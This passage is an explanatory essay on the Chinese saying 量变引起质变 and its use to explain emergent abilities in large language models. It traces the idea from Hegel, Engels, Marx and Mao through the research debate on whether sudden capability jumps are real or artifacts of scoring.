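# "Quantitative change leads to qualitative change" as a Chinese explanation of emergent abilities in large language models

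## The saying and where it comes from

The Chinese saying 量变引起质变 (liàngbiàn yǐnqǐ zhìbiàn), "quantitative change leads to qualitative change", comes from Marxist philosophy. Chinese writers on technology often use it to explain why large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gain new abilities as developers make them bigger. Researchers call an ability "emergent" when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. People also express the same idea without using the saying's exact words. In July 2026, Yin Qi, who chairs the Chinese model developer StepFun, said AI models were crossing a "key critical point" (关键临界点), from tasks lasting seconds to tens of hours of independent work, as Lü Qian (2026) reported in *WAIC现场，国产大模型集体“摸高”*.

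量 means quantity or amount, 变 means change, 引起 means to bring about, and 质 means quality. "Quality" here means what makes a thing the kind of thing it is, not how good it is. Chinese readers can misread it as easily as English readers, because 质量, which joins the two nouns, is the ordinary word for how well made a product is. Water remains the same kind of thing when heated from 50°C to 60°C, but becomes a different kind of thing, though not a better one, when it turns to steam.

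Two variants are common. 量变引发质变 uses a verb closer to "trigger". 从量变到质变, "from quantitative change to qualitative change", gives an order of events and does not quite commit the speaker to a cause. Philosophers use a more formal name, 质量互变规律, "the law of the mutual change of quality and quantity", because in the full doctrine qualitative changes also bring about quantitative ones. The popular wording is a paraphrase, not a quotation from Hegel or Engels, and it covers only the change from quantity to quality.

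### Hegel on measure

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel worked out the idea in the early nineteenth century. His plainest definitions are in the shorter *Encyclopaedia Logic*, under the heading *First subdivision of the Logic*. A thing that loses its quality ceases to be what it is, but it can usually vary in quantity, within limits, and remain what it was. A house remains a house whether it is bigger or smaller, and red remains red whether brighter or darker. Hegel called the union of quality and quantity "measure" (度 in Chinese). In practice, a thing's measure is the range within which its quantity can vary without changing its kind.

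Hegel wrote in *Science of Logic* that "all that exists has a measure". He argued that a thing's quality depends on a quantity that seems free to vary, so a series of changes that each look harmless can destroy the thing. His examples are two old Greek puzzles. Pulling one hair from a head does not make it bald, and removing one grain does not abolish a heap, yet anyone who repeats the step often enough ends with a bald head or no heap. Hegel thought that a person who answers "no, one hair makes no difference" makes a real mistake by treating quantity as if it had nothing to do with quality.

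Later in the book Hegel extends this from a single threshold to a series. As a quantity rises, a thing stays the same in kind over some range, until its quality changes at some point. The new thing has its own range, and the process repeats. Hegel calls the series a "nodal line". Carlson (2003), in *Hegel's Theory of Measure*, compares it to a knotted string, where each knot is a change of kind and only the amount changes between knots. The quantity changes continuously, but the quality changes abruptly, in a transition Hegel calls a leap.

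Hegel was arguing here against people who explain a change by pointing out that it was gradual. He thought gradualness describes only the external side of a change, so it can't explain why one kind of thing gave way to another. As Carlson reads the passage, believers in gradual change assume that the new thing was there all along, only too small to notice, which would mean that nothing ever really comes into being. Hegel was also reluctant to derive the new quality from the old, and wrote that it has not developed out of its predecessor. The Chinese verb 引起 ("bring about") is therefore much more causal than Hegel's wording.

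The standard example is water. Hegel remarked that cooling water "is hard all at once" rather than thickening gradually into a paste and then into ice (quoted in Burbidge 1997, *On rupture, closure and dialectic*). Boiling is the same kind of change. Hibben (1902), in *Hegel's Logic*, explains it by calling temperature the variable and liquidity the constant. The temperature can change over a wide range while the water stays liquid, until it is hot enough to turn to vapour.

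Boiling is a change in the water, and not merely the point where people switch from one word to another, because someone who had no word for steam could still detect it with instruments. In a pot over a steady flame at sea level, the temperature climbs to 100°C and then stops rising, although the flame is still supplying heat. Turning a kilogram of water at 100°C into steam takes more than five times the heat needed to bring it there from the freezing point, and all of that heat goes into separating molecules that attract one another. The steam then fills about 1,600 times the volume of the liquid. A Fahrenheit thermometer would show the same plateau, at 212°F.

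Unlike with water, no instrument detects anything special when the hundredth grain is removed from a heap, and the speaker decides where the heap ends. The two cases are different in kind, although Hegel uses both to illustrate one truth, so anyone who applies the saying to a new example has to decide which case it resembles.

A change in temperature does not always make water change state suddenly. Hegel noted, in the passage that Burbidge quotes, that undisturbed water can stay liquid at its freezing point until a slight shock turns it solid. Pressure also affects the change, and above about 218 atmospheres, heated water goes from a dense fluid to a thin one without boiling.

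### Engels and Marx

Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, turned Hegel's account into a law of nature. In *Dialectics of Nature*, an unfinished manuscript of the 1870s and 1880s, he argued that Hegel had wrongly imposed the laws of dialectics on the world as laws of thought instead of drawing them from it. Engels reduced these laws to three, and the first is the transformation of quantity into quality "and vice versa". In physical terms, he wrote, a body can change in quality only by gaining or losing matter or energy, which he called motion.

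Engels's restatement differs slightly from the Chinese saying. He wrote that a change of kind cannot happen without a change of amount, whereas the saying means that a change of amount will produce a change of kind. A person can accept either claim and reject the other. Engels held both, since he also described the freezing, boiling and melting points of substances as Hegelian nodes, but his evidence does not support them equally.

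Engels took his favourite evidence from chemistry. In *Anti-Dühring*, his 1877 polemic against the philosopher Eugen Dühring, he goes through the fatty acids, whose molecules all follow the formula CₙH₂ₙO₂. Adding one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms to any acid in the series gives the next one, which is a distinct substance. Formic acid boils at 100°C, acetic acid at 118°C, propionic acid at 140°C, butyric acid at 162°C and valerianic acid at 175°C. The series continues up to melissic acid, which has thirty carbon atoms and no boiling point, because it breaks down before it evaporates.

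It is a good example of how kinds can depend on amounts, but a poor example of a nodal line. Every addition yields a new substance, so there is no range over which atoms accumulate and nothing happens. The boiling points also climb in fairly even steps. Engels knew about this regularity and treated it as a strength, pointing out that chemists could predict the properties of undiscovered members of a series from the known ones. He likewise credited Dmitri Mendeleev with describing the element gallium before anyone had found it.

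Isomers fit Engels's argument less well. They are qualitatively different substances whose molecules contain the same atoms in the same numbers but in different arrangements. Engels replied that the number of atoms determines how many arrangements are possible. That is true, but the arrangement still determines which substance results.

In his best-known illustration, Engels cites Napoleon on fights between French cavalry, who were disciplined but rode badly, and the Mamelukes of Egypt, who were superb horsemen but lacked discipline. Two Mamelukes were more than a match for three Frenchmen, and 100 Mamelukes were equal to 100 Frenchmen. But 300 Frenchmen could generally beat 300 Mamelukes, and 1,000 Frenchmen always beat 1,500. Engels explains that discipline works through closed order and planned manoeuvre. A handful of riders cannot form a closed order, so a detachment needs a certain minimum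 size before discipline gives it an advantage.

In the same chapter, Engels illustrates the "vice versa" with Marx's account of factory work, where changes in the quantity of a thing alter its quality and changes in its quality alter its quantity. Many people working together create what Marx called a "new power", different from the sum of their separate efforts. In the other direction, a workshop that divides the labour differently can produce more goods with the same number of workers.

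In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx argues that not every sum of money can become capital. Suppose a labourer works eight hours a day to cover his own wages and four more for his employer. An employer with two labourers collects eight hours of surplus, enough to live as well as one of them. To live twice as well and also put half of the surplus back into the business, he needs eight labourers and a correspondingly larger outlay. Below that he may have to work alongside his men, and Marx calls him a hybrid, a "small master". Above a certain minimum he can spend all his time directing the labour of others and selling what they make. Marx says this confirms Hegel's law, by which "merely quantitative differences beyond a certain point pass into qualitative changes". This remark is much closer to the Chinese saying than anything in the *Science of Logic*. Marx adds that the minimum varies by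 industry and period, so it can't be derived from the law and has to be worked out from the facts of each trade.

Dühring mocked the passage. He took Marx to be arguing that because quantity turns into quality, a large enough advance of money turns into capital. Engels answered that this was the very opposite of what Marx had written. Marx had first shown, from wages and hours, why capital needs a minimum size, and only then observed that the result agreed with Hegel. The case was evidence for the law, and the law was no part of the explanation of the case. By that standard, a writer who says that a language model gained an ability because quantitative change leads to qualitative change is reasoning in the way Engels accused Dühring of pinning on Marx. (Whether anyone could test a law of this kind is a separate objection.)

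### The route into the Chinese classroom

Engels's three laws reached China largely through Soviet textbooks. Knight (1990), in *Basic Laws, Affirmation And Negation*, traces Mao Zedong's 1937 philosophical writings to such texts, including a volume by Mark Mitin and others published in Chinese in 1936. Mao listed the same three laws in his 1937 lecture notes, with the transformation of quality into quantity "and vice versa" second.

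Mao's *On Contradiction* (1937) opens by naming the unity of opposites as the basic law of dialectics. This law holds that everything contains opposed tendencies that depend on and struggle with each other, and that this struggle makes things change. By August 1964, in a conversation with a few colleagues printed in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, Mao was treating the law of quantity and quality as one instance of the unity of opposites, with quantity and quality as the pair. The record is only a transcript of informal talk, but Knight quotes a December 1965 speech in which Mao took the same position. Little of this survives in the popular saying, where accumulation alone produces the change, without any struggle of opposites.

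In the same conversation, Mao derived a prediction from the law, which Engels had said Marx did not do. He argued that communism would have to pass through qualitatively different stages, since quantity changes into quality and quality into quantity, and that millions of years without a change of kind were "unthinkable in the light of dialectics". He included both directions of change here, but in a list of laws from January 1958, which Knight also quotes, he had mentioned only the change from quantitative to qualitative, as the popular saying does.

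Most Chinese people now learn the doctrine at school, in the Marxist philosophy unit of the compulsory politics course. The unit teaches that quantitative change prepares the way for qualitative change, and that qualitative change necessarily follows. The first claim means that the leap cannot happen without accumulation. The second is much stronger, because it means that enough accumulation guarantees the leap. Hegel's example of undisturbed water, which stays liquid at its freezing point until it receives a shock, counts against the second claim unless the shock is added as a requirement. In that case, many other conditions besides quantity may be required too.

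### Quantity in a language model

For a language model, "quantity" can mean several things. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model that training sets. Kimi K3, a Chinese model much discussed in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Lü. Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, and it grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text. Which of the two matters more is open to argument. The computer scientist Tang Jie holds that parameters only store knowledge while computation decides intelligence, a view discussed in 钛媒体's *从数参数到算算力* (August 2026). Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better. For a single prediction it is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69,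 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, in which loss falls smoothly as scale grows. A common form is *L* = *E* + *A*/*C*^α, where *C* is training computation, *E* is a floor that no amount of computation removes, and *A* and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. If α is 0.05, ten times the computation cuts the part of the loss above the floor by about 11 per cent, and the next tenfold increase cuts what remains by about 11 per cent again. Nothing in the formula marks a point at which a model becomes able to add or translate.

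## The case that larger models gain new qualities

Researchers who tested addition directly, however, seemed to find a point at which models become able to do it. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues, mostly at Google, gathered dozens of such results from earlier work and gave what is now the usual definition of an emergent ability. They argued that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models. On a graph against training computation, performance stays near chance until some critical scale and then climbs well above chance. They called this a phase transition, a physics term for changes such as freezing and boiling.

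One of their examples tests whether models can add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit numbers. The testers gave the models no extra training for the task. They put two solved problems before the question, a method called few-shot prompting, and let the model continue the text. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, but the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10²² operations to train, did sharply better. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations.

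Word in Context is a better example for defenders of the saying. The task is to judge whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about a loan, so guessing gets half the answers right. Even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected the design was the reason and suggested training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, which processes text in one direction as GPT-3 does, and it beat chance with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Greater scale was therefore enough without the suggested change in design. The result does not show how sudden the improvement was, because the smaller PaLM in the comparison had 62 billion parameters and the ability could have grown gradually between the two sizes.

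Some techniques go from harmful to helpful as models grow. Finetuning, or further training on chosen examples, can teach a model to follow instructions. It made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but improved much larger ones. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. This is rather like Engels's example of cavalry, whose discipline gave them an advantage only above a certain number of riders. A change from harmful to helpful also looks more like a difference in kind than a rising test score does, because a training method that improves a large model can make a small one worse.

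The scales that Wei and colleagues reported vary enormously:

| Ability | Models | Training operations | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, with written intermediate steps | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 40 million |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Benefiting from instruction finetuning | FLAN | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
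| Answering questions built to invite false answers | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

Computation rises almost 30,000-fold from the top row of the table to the bottom, so language models do not change in kind at any single size. If the saying holds here, it applies to each ability separately.

Method also matters a great deal. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- and five-digit numbers from a prompt. LaMDA models with only 40 million parameters improved at eight-digit sums once researchers had finetuned them to write down intermediate steps. The two results are not directly comparable, because the eight-digit result marks where the technique begins to help, not where accuracy rises above zero. Still, the smaller model used over three thousand times less computation on longer sums, and it is hard to attribute the ability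 to add to size alone when a change of method moves the threshold that far. Wei and colleagues accepted that the threshold for an ability is not fixed and that better data could lower it. They also raised the possibility that strict scoring makes gradual improvement look like a jump, which critics later made their main objection.

### Why there might be thresholds

Wei and colleagues offered few explanations, but one has since gained support. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below. A problem that takes many steps, each depending on the last, may therefore need a model with many layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, and presents this result as a very strong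 argument against the view that emergent abilities are an illusion created by how models are scored.

The argument is good for that problem, because no amount of training will help a model with fewer layers than the minimum. But it shows only that the ability cannot appear without enough layers, which is Engels's version of the law. For the Chinese saying to hold, enough layers must bring the ability, and a deep model can still fail if it is poorly trained.

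Another explanation reconciles sudden abilities with a smoothly falling loss. Shu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models*, a survey from Fudan University in Shanghai, describe a theory by Michaud and colleagues in which a model's competence consists of many small, separate skills. The model learns each skill abruptly, at its own scale. Predicting most words takes several skills, which the model learns at different scales, so the average loss falls smoothly. A complicated task also needs several skills at once, and performance on it stays poor until the model has learned the last of them. In their experiments, Michaud and colleagues found that loss on the words tied to a single skill dropped quickly past some model size. This is the most attractive version of the case because it is consistent with the scaling law and still includes sudden improvements, which appear in the loss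 itself and not just in an exam score.

Researchers still use Wei and colleagues' definition, although it is more than four years old and describes models that are now obsolete. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences, counts more than 5,500 citations of their paper and credits it with making the comparison to phase transitions "concrete and rigorous". This praise is generous, because the paper identifies a phase transition by the shape of a test-score curve and has no equivalent of the constant temperature of boiling water. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the term to reasoning models, which developers train by rewarding successful answers and which work through a problem at length before replying. It also asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if a finer measure shows continuous progress. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language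 Models* (2026) repeated the 2022 definition and added that the suddenness is disputed.

### From Marx to machine learning

Wei and colleagues first define emergence more broadly, as when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior". It is no coincidence that this resembles a principle familiar to anyone who took the politics course in a Chinese school.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) adapted its definition of emergence from Jacob Steinhardt's blog post *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), which takes the idea from the physicist Philip Anderson. One of Steinhardt's examples is uranium, which starts a nuclear reaction only when enough of it is packed densely together. Another is the division of labour, which spread as populations grew and no longer needed nearly everyone to farm. He called both "emergence", although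 the first change is sharp and the second gradual, and kept "phase transition" for sharp changes. The paper does not keep the two terms distinct, so a reader who takes its broad definition to mean a sudden leap is adding a condition that Steinhardt deliberately kept separate.

His clearest case of a sharp change, which researchers call "grokking", involves training time rather than model size. In 2021 Power and colleagues trained networks on mathematical puzzles. After 1,000 steps the networks got every training example right but almost every new example wrong. After about 100,000 steps their accuracy on new examples suddenly began to rise, and by a million steps it was nearly perfect.

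In *More Is Different* (1972), Anderson argued against physicists who thought that only the study of elementary particles was fundamental. He agreed that all matter obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. His first example is ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which has the same shape and twice the weight, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had observed it inverting at a measurable rate. For a sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, it no longer makes sense to expect inversion. In these examples, inversion fades out over a range of sizes. Anderson later discusses sharp phase transitions, using crystals and superconductors, and ties their mathematical sharpness to the limit of infinitely many particles.

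Anderson ends with two illustrations from economics. The first is a single sentence, "Marx said that quantitative differences become qualitative ones". He gives no reference, but it closely matches the remark about money in *Capital*. The second is a conversation in 1920s Paris, in which Fitzgerald says that the rich are different and Hemingway replies that yes, they have more money. Anderson thought this made his point even more clearly, but Hemingway's reply can just as easily be read as denying that the rich differ in anything except how much money they have.

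The Chinese saying and the English definition therefore both go back to Marx. The saying came down through Engels, Soviet textbooks and the classroom, and the definition through the closing remarks of a physicist, Philip Anderson. Marx had little influence on Anderson's argument, which rests on symmetry and would stand without him. But because the saying and the definition share a source, they are not independent evidence. When a Chinese commentator finds that American computer scientists have confirmed the law of quantity and quality, the match is partly due to wording that those scientists inherited from it. Anderson was also cautious about taking his idea far from physics, and allowed that there might be "no useful parallel" between the simplest physical cases and complex cultural and biological ones.

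### 涌现 and 突现

突现, one of two Chinese translations of "emergence", means to appear suddenly. Fu, Khot and Peng (2022) chose it for an early Chinese introduction to emergent abilities, reasoning that these abilities may exist only in large models. That reasoning supports calling the abilities new, but it doesn't show that they appear suddenly.

涌现, now the usual term for emergence, suggests water welling up, but it is also an everyday verb for things appearing in large numbers. Shu and colleagues use it both for the abilities of large models and for the many competitive models that companies had released in the previous three years. A headline containing 涌现 may therefore mean only that many new things have appeared.

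The term has also taken on a broader meaning. In *大模型时代*, the sociologists Chen Zhuo and Chen Yunsong (2026) cite the 2022 paper on emergent abilities by Wei and colleagues, and write that models past a certain size show something like human intelligence. Wei and colleagues claimed only that models beat chance on particular tests.

### A threshold or an era

When Chinese writers apply the saying to AI, they mean either that a model gains an ability once it grows past a certain size, or that AI as a whole has moved to a new stage.

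A clear example of the threshold sense is 锦缎's essay *Anthropic与OpenAI的全部秘密，早已写进1921年的哲学小书里* ("All the secrets of Anthropic and OpenAI were already in a little philosophy book of 1921"), published on the news site ifeng in September 2026. The book is Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*. The essay describes how performance on three-digit addition, multi-step reasoning and instruction following stays close to guesswork in small models, then jumps once models pass a threshold. It sums this up as 量变引发质变 and quotes the Chinese version of Anderson's title, 多者异也.

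锦缎 also proposes a mechanism. If each of *n* independent facts can be true or false, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, so three facts allow eight and ten allow 1,024. According to the essay, each new fact combines with all the old ones, and new abilities appear on their own once the whole space of combinations has formed. The arithmetic is right, but it contains no threshold, because every new fact doubles the number of combinations. The essay's discussion of grokking is stronger, though in that case the model gets more computation and no new facts.

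In December 2025 a user of Huawei's developer forum posted *自监督学习中的相变现象* ("Phase transitions in self-supervised learning"), which describes 从量变到质变的智能涌现, the emergence of intelligence from quantitative to qualitative change. This was the user's view, not the company's. The post includes code that fits an S-shaped curve to performance as models grow and treats the curve's midpoint as the critical size. Every S-curve has a midpoint, however gently it rises, so finding one is not evidence of a leap. The curve's steepness, which the code also reports, is more relevant. The default settings cover models from 1 million to 1 billion parameters, well short of the 13 billion at which GPT-3 could do three-digit sums.

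*人工智能大模型* (2023), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, uses both senses. It says that large models brought a 質變 (the traditional form of 质变) in the technology of AI-generated content, which is a statement about an era. A few pages later, it describes a critical point below which a model does no better than chance and above which abilities suddenly appear.

Yang Jianlei's contribution to *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), in the Party journal *Hongqi Wengao*, uses the phrase only in the era sense. Yang, a professor of computer science at Beihang University, writes that AI is making a leap 从量变到质变, from "discriminative" to "generative" systems. A discriminative system sorts things, such as email into spam and ordinary mail, while a generative one produces new text or images. Few would dispute that this is a change of kind. But Yang does not say what quantitative change led to it,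 and developers train the two kinds of system to do different things, so size cannot be the only difference between them.

Yang also limits the change, writing that however large computing clusters become, the essence (本质) of AI remains an extension of human labour and intellect. In his view AI can undergo a 质变 and still be a tool, so he would have to reject any version of the threshold sense in which a big enough model becomes a mind. This is one article by an academic, which is not enough to establish how official writers in general use the saying. Among executives, Yin Qi's "key critical point" falls between the two senses, because he spoke of models crossing a threshold but measured it in hours of independent work rather than size.

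### Computation as the driver of progress

People use a blunter Chinese slogan, 大力出奇迹 ("great force works miracles"), to describe success through sheer resources. The slogan doesn't imply a threshold, so even someone who believes that every extra chip helps a little can use it.

The best current support for the wider case is also of this kind. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that growing computing power drives progress in machine intelligence. OpenAI became convinced of this around 2017, after several of its projects had kept improving with scale, and sought much more computing power than it had planned. Pachocki gives new algorithms some credit, but sees them "largely as discoveries along the path of scaling", because researchers with more computation tend to make more of them. He writes that, over a span of years, AI keeps becoming more intelligent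 as developers move it to larger computers.

His main example is reasoning. In mid-2023, an OpenAI project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced him the company could scale up the training of models that form their own chains of thought. Three years later, such models operate computers, work with one another and carry out research projects. He describes AI as "grown more than designed", because it results from repeating a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, and says that large training runs still sometimes surprise the people who run them. He expects further jumps in capability, at least as large, within a few years.

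Pachocki works for a company that has invested heavily in computation, but he also sees results that outsiders do not, and his conclusion does little to promote the company, since he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace. His argument is weaker on what he includes in scaling, because training a model to reason was a new method as well as a larger effort. If every new method counts as a product of scale, no advance could be evidence against the view that scale is what matters.

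Pachocki also doesn't claim that abilities arrive at particular model sizes, and his argument would be just as strong if every ability grew gradually. A Chinese retelling, 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), added the idea of a leap four days after the essay came out. It said that stronger intelligence will 涌现 (emerge) with more computing resources, and that an astonishing 质变 (qualitative change) took place when simple algorithms ran on computing clusters of unprecedented size. Pachocki had used "emerge" once, for small mechanisms inside a model, and hadn't mentioned a qualitative change.

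## The case that the jumps come from how abilities are scored

The leaps in Wei and colleagues' graphs are leaps in test scores, which depend on the marking rule as well as on the model. The Stanford computer scientists Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the marking rule produces many of these leaps. They accepted that larger models do better, but doubted that abilities arrive suddenly and at unpredictable model sizes.

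The argument starts from the scaling law. A model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a short word or part of a longer one. If the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, the probability *p* of getting a token right rises smoothly too, because *p* = e^(−loss). Exact-match scoring gives a point only if every token in the answer is right. If errors are independent, the chance of getting a 20-token answer entirely right is *p*²⁰.

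| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Tokens right out of 20, on average | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 19.8 | 82% |

As the model goes from 16 correct tokens to almost 20, its score rises from 1 per cent to 82 per cent. Anyone who sees only the score will think the model has acquired a new ability. Longer answers make the rise look sharper, and the distortion disappears when answers are one token long.

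Small tests make the jump look sharper. At *p* = 0.70 the model gets about one answer in 1,250 completely right, so a test of 100 questions has a more than 90% chance of giving it a score of zero. The graph then stays flat at zero before rising steeply. Errors are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, since a wrong carry in a sum can make the next digit wrong too, but the approximate curve has the same shape as the published ones.

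Multiple-choice tests distort in another way, because they usually give a point only if the model puts more probability on the right option than on any other. With two options, a probability of 0.49 on the right one earns nothing and 0.51 earns full marks. If many questions are close to that threshold, a slight improvement can raise the overall score sharply. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability on the right answer, would fall only from 0.26 to 0.24 for the same change.

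### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested this on arithmetic, the best-known example of an emergent ability. They had OpenAI's GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, then scored the same answers by different rules. Under exact-match scoring, performance jumped as the models grew when the answer had four or five digits. When they instead counted how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer, the models improved smoothly with size. This smooth trend is based on few data points, because the family had only four sizes, with a gap from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters.

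They also kept the strict scoring rule and wrote more test questions. Even the smallest model then scored above chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer at roughly the rate the formula predicts. This is the stronger evidence against a leap, because the testers did not switch to an easier standard.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which researchers had reported many emergent abilities. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In a list compiled by hand by Jason Wei, more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Google's LaMDA models showed sudden jumps on some multiple-choice tasks, but the jumps disappeared when the tasks were scored with the Brier score.

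The 92 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how often testers used those two rules overall. The count of metrics also depends on a formula for spotting emergence, which compares a model family's whole range of scores with the typical step from one size to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* calls the criteria debatable. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that with so many tasks, metrics and model families, some combination will show a leap by chance. They put the number of combinations at around a million, although the figures they give multiply to about 88,000, and the warning holds for either number.

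For the last test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no reports of emergence. One kind of network compresses a photograph and rebuilds it, and its average error falls smoothly as the network grows. When they instead counted the share of photographs rebuilt with an error below a chosen cut-off, an "ability" to rebuild images appeared abruptly. They produced the same effect in networks that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a set correctly.

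This proves that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that one did so in every reported case. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this, and deny claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### A leap that depends on the ruler

A lamp wired to light up when a pan of water reaches 60°C changes suddenly, but the water is the same kind of thing at 61°C as at 59°C. Boiling shows up on any instrument that can track it. If a model's leap disappears when researchers score the same answers by a different rule, the leap is like the lamp lighting up, and the model has not changed in kind in Hegel's sense. Of Hegel's examples, the heap of grain is the closest to this case.

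But Marx's example of the law would also fail this test. The surplus grows evenly with each labourer the employer hires, and the line between small master and capitalist matters because of what the employer can do after crossing it. A follower of Marx could therefore accept all of Schaeffer and colleagues' calculations and still apply the saying to what people can do with a model.

Jason Wei defends emergence on similar grounds in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post replying to the critics. He argues that a person who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei sees no use in giving it partial credit and thinks any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise holds that the dispute is partly about what a score indicates about mastery of the task, not only about the mathematics of the metric.

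This seems right about usefulness, since a program that gets only a third of its sums right is no use for keeping accounts. But it places the qualitative change in what people can use the model for, while the Chinese writers who apply the saying to model size usually mean that the model itself changed.

Wei also argues that some leaps remain when the metric changes. When models transcribe text into the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself has a large kink. On some BIG-Bench tasks, metrics that give partial credit rise sharply at the same model size as strict metrics do. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* adds modular arithmetic, questions about chemical elements and French–English translation as cases that are hard to explain by scoring alone.

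His strongest evidence is a group of tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then improves sharply. Exact-match scoring can make a steady rise look like a jump, but it can't make one look like a fall, so in these cases the model's answers must actually have gotten worse before they improved.

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the critique does not explain which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, and that the abilities are "still unpredictable" in that sense. Wei had similarly complained that he knew of no substantial evidence that a smooth measure on small models could predict a strict score on a large one.

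### Growth below the detection limit

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), a group based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took up that problem in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They begin by writing that it seems "qualitative changes happen inside the model", which is almost a translation of the saying. They then ask whether the tests are too coarse. They reject switching metrics, because a smooth substitute does not explain the sudden rise in the score that people care about, but they agree with Schaeffer and colleagues about the tests' resolution.

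The researchers had each model attempt a question until it succeeded, up to about 100,000 times. If the first right answer came on the 50,000th attempt, they estimated the success rate at 1 in 50,000. They trained models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters. Small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and the success rate rose steadily with model size.

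Hu and colleagues used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict how their largest model would do on HumanEval, a programming test. They predicted a success rate of 5.987 per cent, and the model achieved 5.990. This was their most accurate prediction. On a task of naming films from emoji, which researchers often cite as emergent, the same method predicted 0.31 per cent and the model achieved 0.26. That prediction was off by about a fifth, but it still shows that the ability was far from unpredictable.

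On Carlson's reading, Hegel's gradualist opponents thought that a new thing had been there all along, too small to notice, and they would have been right about these abilities.

Hu and colleagues found a kind of growth that the critique doesn't cover. On five of eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an odd pattern from examples in the prompt, success grew faster with model size than the formula they derived from the scaling law allows. The growth on these five tasks was still smooth, but it sped up. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, so there were too few points to judge. Hu and colleagues also proved that if a task has several steps and success at each step follows the formula, success at the whole task grows more slowly than the formula. Multiplying probabilities, as exact-match scoring does, therefore can't produce this acceleration.

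Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain more than one internal circuit for a task. A circuit that improves slowly with size accounts for most of the performance in small models, and one that improves quickly does so in larger ones. If that is right, the way models solve the task changes with size, but the score does not jump. The saying does not distinguish a change in method from a jump in score. The evidence is thin, and they describe their own validation as superficial. They used 20 questions per task and no model above 2.4 billion parameters, and their two-circuit curve has more freedom to fit the data than the formula it beat.

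### Leaps that survive a change of measure

Researchers have since become clearer about what would count as a real leap. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes scoring a test both by its usual rule and by a continuous measure, such as the probability of the right answer. If the continuous measure also jumps, the scoring rule is not the cause. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also proposes separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, and looking for changes inside the model that come before the visible jump.

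Some jumps still appear when the scoring method can't create them. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model reads a string of numbers, then the same string with the last number missing, and has to supply that number. The answer is a single token and they recorded its probability, so neither a long answer nor a scoring cut-off could distort the result. The probability stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next, at most 1,000 steps later in a run of 143,000.

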